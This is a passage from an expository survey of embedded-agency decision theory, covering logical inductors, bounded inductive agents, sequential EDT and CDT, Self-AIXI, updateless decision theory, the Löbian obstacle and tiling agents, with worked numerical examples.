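He had not constructed such an agent, and he describes a difficulty in teaching it the right counterfactuals. Take a Newcomb problem with $1 in the small box and $10 in the large one if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box. Suppose the agent is evenly undecided, takes one box, and gets $10. Two groups of traders had made these predictions:

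| | One box pays | Both boxes pay |
|---|---|---|
| Causal traders | $5 | $6 |
| Logical traders | $10 | $1 |

If the bets are conditional, traders get back their stakes on the act the agent did not perform, so the causal traders lose money and the agent learns to take one box. Bets on counterfactual expectations instead stay open. If the causal traders have most of the money, market prices may imply that taking both boxes would have paid $11, and the logical traders may never recover their losses. Conditional bets would help here, although they protected the rich trader's false belief about the ten.

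### Following the best credible promise

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) try to avoid these difficulties by asking less of the agent. They accept that randomizing can fix an agent that maximizes a logical inductor's expectations, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require an agent to randomize.

In their theory, an agent faces a sequence of decision problems, each a finite set of options. In each round, it chooses an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define rewards for options the agent did not choose. A *hypothesis* is a method that, in each round, recommends an option and promises a reward for it. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in a round if the hypothesis promises a higher reward than the agent estimates.

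A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions. The first is that it does not overestimate in the long run:

(total of its estimates − total of its rewards) / number of rounds tends to 0 or less.

The second is that it *covers* every hypothesis in some chosen set, such as all those that a program can compute within a certain time. For each one, it either rejects the hypothesis only finitely many times or has good reason to keep rejecting it. A good reason is a set of test rounds, in which the agent did what the hypothesis recommended, where the hypothesis's record

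total reward in the tests − total promised in the tests

falls without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids either the reward it promises or its wealth, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. All hypotheses also receive a small allowance, so one that has lost its wealth can eventually bid again.

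Suppose the auction faces the five-and-ten problem, with rewards of 0.5 for taking the five and 1 for taking the ten. One hypothesis recommends the five and promises 0.9, which is more than the actual reward. The other recommends the ten and promises 1. They start with budgets of 0.80 and 0.55, respectively, and each receives an allowance of 0.10 after every round.

| Round | Bid for the five | Bid for the ten | Agent takes | Reward |
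|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | Five | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Ten | 1 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 1.00 | Ten | 1 |

In round 1, the first hypothesis pays 0.80 and earns 0.50, which leaves it with 0.60, including its allowance. In round 2, the second hypothesis pays 0.65 and earns 1, which raises its wealth to 1.10. From then on, it can bid the full 1 it promises and outbid the first hypothesis, which never bids more than 0.9.

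A hypothesis that recommends the five but exaggerates its reward by promising 1 would cause more trouble, since it could tie with the honest one. But it would lose 0.5 with each win and have to save up before bidding 1 again. In the actual construction, the allowances shrink over time, though each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit. If the allowance in round n is 1/n, the total after a million rounds is only about 14.4, enough for fewer than thirty such wins. The agent therefore keeps testing the exaggerating hypothesis, but in a shrinking share of rounds.

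The two conditions alone imply that the agent learns to take the ten. A hypothesis that recommends the ten and promises 1 always keeps its promise, so its record is 0 on any set of tests. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely many times, and from some round onwards its estimate is 1. Because the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must approach 1, which requires taking the ten in almost every round. The rich trader's strategy no longer works, because a hypothesis can't win by predicting a low reward for the ten. Once the hypothesis that recommends the ten can bid its full promise, a hypothesis that favours the five can win only by promising as much as the ten pays, and it then loses the difference between that promise and the five's reward from its own wealth.

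The same argument works for any option that reliably pays a certain amount, if efficient hypotheses can identify the option and the amount. It covers a problem that a logically omniscient agent can't solve. One option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew both values in advance would always choose the option it had predicted it wouldn't choose. The inductive agent learns to take the 0.5. In Newcomb's problem it learns to take one box, so Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally choose as EDT does, although the agents don't work by maximizing expected utility.

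### Existence, games and limits

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any list of hypotheses that a program can generate and that each run within a given time limit, some program is a boundedly rational inductive agent covering them all. This agent needs more time than the hypotheses do, by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Some extra time is necessary unless the agent has no real choices or almost always expects the maximum reward. If the agent ran within the hypotheses' own time limit, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option, and promise the maximum reward of 1, and the agent would keep rejecting that hypothesis without ever testing it.

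They also study two such agents that play a game against each other repeatedly, each trying only to do well in the current round. In the long run, each gets at least the amount it could guarantee itself with a fixed move. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, that amount is 1, the payoff from defecting against a defector. For any mixture of outcomes that gives both players more than this, some pair of agents will play arbitrarily close to that mixture. The players can therefore settle on cooperating and getting 2 each, or on a mixture in which one averages 2.4 and the other 1.2.

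The proof builds the two agents as a pair. They mostly cooperate, but when one tests a hypothesis that recommends defecting, the other defects in the same round. Each agent keeps a fixed estimate between 1 and 2 and tests only hypotheses that promise more. A hypothesis that recommends defecting therefore earns 1 in each test, less than it promised, so its record keeps getting worse. This shows that cooperation is consistent with the theory, but not that two separately designed agents would end up cooperating.

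The guarantees hold only in the long run, and the theory doesn't specify how much an agent should trust a promise when it faces a choice only once. The agent also ignores how its actions affect later rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could also give the agent the kind of coherent beliefs that logical induction provides.

### Beliefs about acts the agent will not perform

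An agent that maximizes a logical inductor's expectations needs a belief about every option, including those it will reject. Exploration lets the agent test these beliefs by making it sometimes take each option. In Troll Bridge, the agent derives such a belief by valid reasoning but would have done better without it. Demski's remedy gives the agent a second set of these beliefs.

A boundedly rational inductive agent only needs an estimate for the option it is about to choose. The losing hypotheses still make claims about other options, but the agent does not have to believe them. How much a claim counts depends on the hypothesis's wealth, which comes partly from rounds in which the agent followed its recommendation. If the bridge holds whenever the agent crosses, the agent learns to cross, by the same argument that leads it to take the ten. A proof that crossing ends badly would not by itself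 keep the agent off the bridge, so the argument from Löb's theorem does not apply. But because every crossing in the auction tests a hypothesis, a troll could still stop the agent from crossing by blowing up the bridge whenever the agent was running such a test.

Oesterheld and colleagues also give an example in which judging an agent by what its other options would have paid favors the worse choice. In a version of Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability that the agent takes the first option. That option pays 0.25 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more. An agent certain to take the first option gets 0.75, but the second would have paid 1, so it has a *regret* of 0.25. An agent certain to take the second gets only 0.25 but has no regret, because the first would have paid the same. Many theories of learning require average regret to approach zero, which here would require the agent to favor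 the second option and earn less.

Without promises, an agent that repeats whatever policy has been followed by high rewards can end up favoring a worse policy. Suppose an agent chooses a number from a list in each round and receives that number as its reward. One policy always takes the largest number, and another takes the smallest number above 0.5, if there is one. If the agent happens to test the first policy only on lists of small numbers and the second only on lists with large ones, the second will look better even though it is worse. Promises correct for this because each hypothesis predicts a reward for the particular list the agent faces, and the agent compares the actual reward with that prediction.

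The inductive agent therefore replaces most beliefs about untaken acts with tests, which are dangerous in the same way as exploration. Suppose a hypothesis recommends pressing the button that destroys the world, with an estimated reward of 1. The agent must try the button to satisfy the criterion, unless it already expects the maximum reward in nearly every round.

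## How an agent should treat its own later choices

Many choices are only worth making if the agent will choose well later. Buying a plane ticket, for example, makes sense only if the buyer later chooses to go to the airport. An embedded agent can treat that later choice as an event to predict, like the weather, or as something to decide now.

### Two sequential versions of EDT and one of CDT

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) study an agent that acts, observes the result, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. The environment has a hidden state that can influence both what the agent observes and what it does. The agent's model therefore assigns probabilities to the agent's own acts.

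To evaluate a policy, or rule for turning what it observes into acts, the agent needs a probability for each thing it might observe next. EDT allows two ways to calculate this:

- The *action-evidential* version conditions on the next act only.
- The *policy-evidential* version conditions on following the whole policy from now until the last step.

CDT has only one version. When a CDT agent imagines performing an act, whether its next or a later one, it ignores whatever normally causes the act, so the act is no evidence about the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent therefore makes the same prediction about the next observation whether it imagines its whole policy or only its next act.

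The two versions of EDT disagree in an example about a parasite that infects half the population and makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can see a doctor, who removes any parasite, at a cost of 4. If it stays at home, an infection costs it 10. A healthy agent that stays at home always meets a kitten, and an infected one does so with probability 0.2. Petting the kitten is worth 1, and infected agents are more likely to do it. An agent that meets no kitten still has to answer "yes" or "no" at the second step, but its answer has no effect and is equally likely to be either. Among 100 agents that stay at home, the numbers are:

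| | Infected | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Meets no kitten, answers "yes" | 20 | 0 |
| Meets no kitten, answers "no" | 20 | 0 |
| Meets a kitten, pets it | 8 | 10 |
| Meets a kitten, leaves it alone | 2 | 40 |

Under either version, an agent that meets a kitten leaves it alone, because petting it would be strong evidence of infection. The versions differ about the doctor:

- Under the action-evidential version, the agent expects to meet no kitten with probability 0.4, in which case it is infected. With probability 0.6 it meets one and leaves it alone, and its chance of infection is then 2/42. Staying at home scores 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (2/42) × (−10) ≈ −4.3, so the agent pays 4 for the doctor.
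- Under the policy-evidential version, the agent conditions from the start on answering "no" and leaving any kitten alone. That leaves 62 of the 100 agents, of whom 22 are infected. Staying at home scores (22/62) × (−10) ≈ −3.5, so the agent stays at home.

Everitt and colleagues explain that the second agent treats the fact that it would leave a kitten alone as evidence that it is healthy. But their calculation also relies on the pointless answer from agents that meet no kitten. An infected agent that meets no kitten trivially satisfies the material implication "if I meet a kitten, I leave it alone", because the first part is false. Conditioning on the policy removes half of these agents only because they also have to answer "no". If they didn't have to answer, 42 of the remaining 82 agents would be infected, staying at home would score −5.1, and the second agent would see the doctor too.

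One could instead condition on what the agent would do if it met a kitten. One fifth of infected agents and four fifths of healthy ones would leave the kitten alone, so the chance of infection would be 0.2 and staying at home would score −2. The policy-evidential version therefore depends on what it means to follow a policy in situations that never arise.

### Protecting oneself from a later choice

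A policy is *time-consistent* if the agent still prefers each act when the time comes to perform it. Everitt and colleagues require every policy their theories recommend to be time-consistent.

Suppose an agent can look inside the opaque box in Newcomb's problem before choosing. The predictor is 99% reliable, and the box is equally likely to be full or empty before the agent considers its own choice. Looking and then taking only the opaque box has a policy-evidential value of $990,000. But this policy is not time-consistent, because once the agent sees what is in the opaque box, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking only that one. Under either version of EDT, the agent therefore refuses to look, even though looking is free.

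An agent that follows CDT doesn't mind looking, since it takes both boxes anyway. But before the predictor makes the forecast, it will pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both. It expects $700,000 with the contract, which will make it take one box, and $501,000 without it. The agent that avoids free information and the one that buys this contract both do so because of what they would otherwise choose later.

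### Choosing one act at a time

An agent that plans a whole sequence of acts assumes that it will control all of them. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can corrupt its computations and make it misbehave. AIXI plans its future acts and never predicts them, so it would keep going back into such a room, each time planning to behave properly.

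An agent could instead choose only its next act and learn to predict its later ones from its past behaviour. *Self-AIXI*, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, works this way. Meulemans and colleagues explain that it has one probability distribution over environments and another over the policies it might be following. It can learn that it regularly picks the act that looks best, and expect to keep doing so. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this with human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

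If an agent chooses one act at a time and correctly predicts that it will do so in every situation, including those it doesn't expect to reach, it does as well as it would by planning. Its last choice will be the best one available, so the choice before it will be too, and so on back to the present. Catt and colleagues offered a proof that Self-AIXI matches AIXI in the long run. Wyeth objects that they never show that the agent's real policy is among those it considers, and that one of their assumptions is nearly the same as their conclusion. A *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that predicts programs that can themselves consult it, can close the first gap.

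Wyeth illustrates the second problem with an agent that wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. If it doubts that it would swim, it may never jump in and find out. Wyeth announced a theorem that an agent behaves nearly optimally if it is nearly certain about how it chooses, but has since marked the theorem as broken and doubts that it is true as stated.

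To see what goes wrong in the example, suppose that reaching the other island is worth 10, staying is worth 0, and drowning is worth −100. The agent is 99% sure that it is sound, meaning it always takes the act that looks best. It assigns a 1% probability to being faulty, in which case it jumps in and sinks.

- If a sound agent would jump, jumping scores 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9, so the agent jumps.
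- If a sound agent would stay, only a faulty agent would jump, so jumping scores −100 and the agent stays.

Either belief is self-fulfilling. Reducing the doubt from 1% to one in a million doesn't remove the second possibility, because the agent's confidence in itself doesn't cover an act it expects never to perform. The agent that feared cosmic rays had the same problem. An agent that planned the whole sequence would jump and swim, but it would also walk back into the radioactive room. Wyeth thinks a specially chosen reflective oracle might repair the theorem.

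### A card game in which it pays to keep a secret

An agent might settle its later choices in advance instead of predicting them. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the benefit with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then announces a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high, so he does best by announcing the probability he believes. They play only once, and Bob is good at working out how Alice reasons.

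Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob announces 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best possible result. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob can infer that any card she hides is high.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a low card, hide a high one | $0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Never show a card | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

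Before drawing, Alice would want to commit to never showing her card. After drawing a low one, she can save 25 cents by breaking the commitment and showing it, and the 75 cents that this would cost her with a high card no longer seems to matter. The argument for secrecy depends on Bob's insight into her strategy. If he always announced 0.5 for a hidden card, showing low cards would reduce her average loss to 12.5 cents.

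According to Demski and Garrabrant, this game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging, which Demski and colleagues describe with stakes of $10 and $100. Before the coin toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. After the toss, the agent that has to pay just loses $10.

### Transparent Newcomb and updateless decision theory

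In *transparent Newcomb*, the agent can see into both boxes. The small box contains $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the small box behind after seeing that the large box is empty. In this case, the agent sees that the large box is empty.

Under both EDT and CDT, the agent takes the $1,000, since nothing else is on offer. But an agent that would leave it usually finds the large box full. If the forecast is 95% reliable, the average winnings are:

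- Leave the small box if the large one is empty, and take both if it is full: 0.95 × 1,001,000 = $950,950.
- Take everything in either case: 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = $51,000.

One time in twenty, the first agent sees an empty box, leaves the $1,000, and gets nothing. With a perfect predictor, this would never happen. If the predictor instead forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, the best policy changes to leaving the $1,000 when the large box is full and taking it when the large box is empty.

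*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends whatever the agent would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. In its standard form, the agent chooses

arg max E(U | my policy is π), where π ranges over policies.

The expectation E uses the agent's *prior*, its probabilities before any observation. The agent then does what the chosen policy prescribes for its observations. Under UDT, Alice hides her low card, and the agent in transparent Newcomb leaves the small box when the large one is empty.

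Dai's original version of updateless decision theory chose one response at a time, using the prior to evaluate each. Demski and colleagues describe a case where this method fails. An agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. Suppose its prior gives probability 0.9 to pressing red on the other occasion. Then the expected value of pressing red is 0.9 × $5 = $4.50 and that of pressing green is 0.1 × $10 = $1, so the agent presses red both times and gets $5 instead of $10. Dai corrected this in 2010 by having the agent choose its whole policy at once.

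Soares and Fallenstein argue that an updating agent that follows CDT can get the same benefits by making commitments only if it commits early enough. Before someone copies the agent for the twin prisoner's dilemma, it would change its own code so as to cooperate. After the copying, it treats the twin's choice as independent of its own and refuses to make the same change. CDT therefore recommends commitments that help only with problems that have not yet begun.

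Anyone with an old copy of the agent's code can exploit this. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, a researcher who has read the code can release a virus that will cost them both $150 million unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher releases it only if confident that the agent will pay. After the researcher has obtained the code but before the researcher decides, the agent can commit to refusing. The researcher could predict that commitment from the code and would then not release the virus. But a CDT agent treats the prediction as independent of what it does now, so it doesn't commit, and it pays. Choosing a whole policy by its causal effects doesn't help either. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent also needs logical counterfactuals, in which the prediction changes along with the choice.

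### Are acts and policies different questions?

One way to reconcile these theories is to treat them as answers to different questions, one about acts and one about policies. For an agent that sees an empty box, taking the $1,000 is the best act, but leaving it is part of the best policy. Demski attributes this view to Herrmann and finds a similar one in Will MacAskill's critique of functional decision theory. According to Demski, Wyeth would make the theory of acts and the theory of policies separate fields.

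Demski rejects this reconciliation for two reasons. The first relies on his distinction between a moment of choice and a full decision problem. A full problem may use the agent's decision procedure more than once, for example when a predictor works out how the agent would respond to an empty box. If the problem is calibrated, so that the agent's beliefs match what happens, a designer can compare procedures by their average results. In transparent Newcomb, the procedure that leaves the small box does better. On this view, the choice at the empty box is one output of the procedure and doesn't need a separate standard.

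This argument depends on how strictly one defines calibration. Demski considers a looser definition, which lets a predictor imagine an agent that is certain it sees an empty box when there is no such box. On a stricter definition, the imagined agent must allow that it may be imaginary. An agent that sees an empty box and thinks there is a 50% chance that it exists only in the predictor's imagination has an ordinary causal reason to leave the $1,000, because doing so may make the predictor fill the real box. Updating would then do no harm. Demski prefers the looser definition because it is more general, but concedes that the two may turn out to cover the same problems.

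Demski's second reason is that an agent is a collection of decisions with shared purposes, much as an animal's organs serve the same animal. Good advice should not make those decisions work against each other. Under one test, advice fails if the agent would prefer some other combination of choices at every decision involved. Pressing red twice fails this test because on both occasions the agent would prefer pressing green twice.

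However, Alice's policy of showing low cards passes the test, since hiding a low card would cost her 25 cents when she chooses. Her policy fails only if, holding a low card, she still cares about what she would have lost with a high one. Demski allows that an agent may care only about the actual world and may therefore refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. The second argument thus rules out some self-defeating combinations of choices, but not updating.

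Demski also concedes that UDT has drawbacks. EDT and CDT need only the agent's present beliefs and values, plus causal information for CDT. UDT also needs a prior, which the decision problem doesn't supply. This is a small problem for an agent like AIXI, which already has a prior, but a much bigger one for an agent whose basic concepts change as it learns.

### A prior for mathematics

For a coin toss, the natural prior is what the agent believed before the toss, but a mathematical fact has no equivalent moment. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. It asks for $10 if the digit is odd, and pays $100 if the digit is even and the agent would have paid had it been odd. The agent calculates the digit and finds it is odd.

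A policy of paying is worth $45 if the agent's prior gives each parity a probability of 0.5, but −$10 if the prior already includes the digit. The digit was fixed all along, so the value changed only because the agent had calculated more. A faster agent would have known the digit sooner, and nothing makes one stage of ignorance the right one at which to fix the policy.

An agent that knows its own program cannot choose a policy using complete mathematical knowledge, because it would already know its policy and have no others to compare. Choosing with the least knowledge also fails. Demski and colleagues call the prior of a logically uncertain agent "terrible", since a logical inductor's first prices can be almost anything. An agent that stuck to a policy chosen from those prices would ignore everything it later worked out.

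They suggest a rule for when an agent should use new information, based on a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased. The agent first sees several practice tosses. It then has to decide whether those tosses should affect its answer, and this depends on what the predictor does:

- If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses that actually occurred, the agent should use them to estimate the bias. It should pay if the probability of the losing side is below 10/11, since 100 × (1 − 10/11) = 10 × 10/11.
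- If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses that the agent might have seen, the agent should pay whatever it saw, provided that every bias was equally likely at the start.

In both cases, UDT uses the evidence exactly when the predictor does. Demski and colleagues want logically uncertain agents to treat the results of calculation the same way, acting as if they had updated on them unless there is a good reason not to. They have not yet found conditions on an agent's prior that guarantee this.

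This is difficult partly because a policy needs a list of possible observations, and it is unclear what an agent observes when it thinks. Demski and colleagues propose counting the agent's whole belief state as the observation. But on any given day a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those prices would be longer than any of those sentences. Sam Eisenstat has proposed adding rules for such long sentences, so that changes in the inductor's beliefs again look like ordinary conditioning. Demski and Martín Soto constructed a logically uncertain version of UDT in 2023, but Demski and colleagues say it is not a very good one.

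Even when no mathematics is involved, an earlier self may lack the capacity to plan for all its later choices. An agent that will receive the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions could see about a million different sets of answers, and if it has two acts available for each set, it has about 2^1,000,000 policies to compare. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent is supposed to compare them before it has learned or grown. It may also meet possibilities later that it could not have described earlier, and so could not have assigned prior probabilities to. The LessWrong post *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a compromise in which the agent lets some of its probabilities change without fully updating on what it observes.

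### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that can't settle every later choice in advance has to leave some to its later self. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to driving in an unfamiliar city, where a driver may plan the route beforehand but trusts herself to handle the details when she gets there. They call it *Vingean reflection* when an agent trusts its later self to pursue its goals without being able to predict exactly what that self will do. A logically omniscient agent never needs such trust, because if it knows that it will choose rationally, it also knows what it will choose.

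For an agent that acts only on proofs, Löb's theorem makes such trust difficult. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle* in 2013. Suppose an agent performs an act only if its formal system proves that the act serves its goal. It is considering whether to build a successor, which could also be its own later self, that uses the same system and the same rule. For any act b that the successor might perform, let P be the sentence "if the successor does b, the goal is achieved". As before, □P means that P is provable. Then:

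1. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove P for every such act.
2. It knows that the successor will do b only if the successor has proved P, so it knows that b will happen only if □P is true.
3. To conclude that b is safe, it needs to get from □P to P, so it tries to prove □P → P.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves □P → P only if it proves P.
5. The agent therefore has to find a proof of P itself, for each act, before it can approve the successor.

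Trusting a successor's proof of P only when the agent can already prove P itself defeats the purpose of having a successor that can work things out later. Adding □P → P as an axiom for every P, where □P means that the extended system proves P, makes that system inconsistent, because by Löb's theorem it then proves 0 = 1. An agent can trust a successor with a weaker system if its own system proves that the weaker one is reliable. But that successor can trust only a still weaker system, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

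The obstacle also affects logics of knowledge and belief. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard ones become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own reasoning. This happens because these logics satisfy the three conditions behind Löb's theorem, and the usual logics of knowledge also assume that whatever an agent knows is true (□P → P for every P, where □P means "the agent knows P"). The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency while keeping a recognizable account of human knowledge and belief.

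*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a partial solution for agents that act on proofs. The agents all use the same nonstandard formal system, but each has its own criterion for approving an act. Later agents' criteria appear to be stricter, which lets each agent accept what its successor will do. The criteria contain numbers without definite values, roughly like "some very large number", so in practice the criteria are all equivalent and no agent is weaker than its predecessor. The paper describes a solution within standard logic as unlikely.

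An agent could also trust its later self without any proof. Demski and Garrabrant warn that such agents tend to be consistent but untrustworthy. In the procrastination paradox, such an agent may never push a button, because each day it trusts itself to push it later.

### Tiling agents

A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them does not want to change them, so they repeat over time like tiles on a floor. *Seeking Collaborators*, an outline of research on the subject, identifies an agent's trust in its later self as the main requirement for avoiding harmful changes. It lists several uses for tiling results, such as determining when an AI system would keep its safety properties and when people could justifiably trust it.

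Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues build on this with agents that maximize expected utility, although using probabilities did not solve the Troll Bridge problem. Their simplest result is for the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once. They assume a fair environment, in which an agent's utility depends only on what its policy makes it do. For any policy that changes the agent's code, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without the change. Both have the same expected utility because the environment is fair, so the agent never strictly prefers to change itself.

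This result involves little trust, because a single calculation fixes every choice. Demski and colleagues therefore prove another theorem for the version that chooses one response at a time. Here the agent knows that its other choices will follow the same rule, but need not know which acts they will be. The theorem requires several further assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes only one response and can't force further changes.
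- The agent expects its separate choices to be well coordinated.
- The agent expects the act that its rule selects to be at least as good as the best act it can identify.

The last assumption is strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is. The proof also requires the agent to calculate expectations about its own expectations. The researchers hope to replace these assumptions with results about logically uncertain agents.

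In this work, an agent changes itself only through special acts that are certain to succeed. According to the *Understanding Trust project update*, a follow-up called *Communication & Trust* drops that distinction and lets any act have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is closer to the case of Wyeth's robot, whose later choices are at risk whenever it enters a radioactive room. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a profile from a research mentoring programme, describes another project, about agents that do update, on when one logical inductor should trust another. The first inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the second represents progress by AI. A logical inductor is already guaranteed to trust its own future beliefs, but not those of an inductor with a different history.
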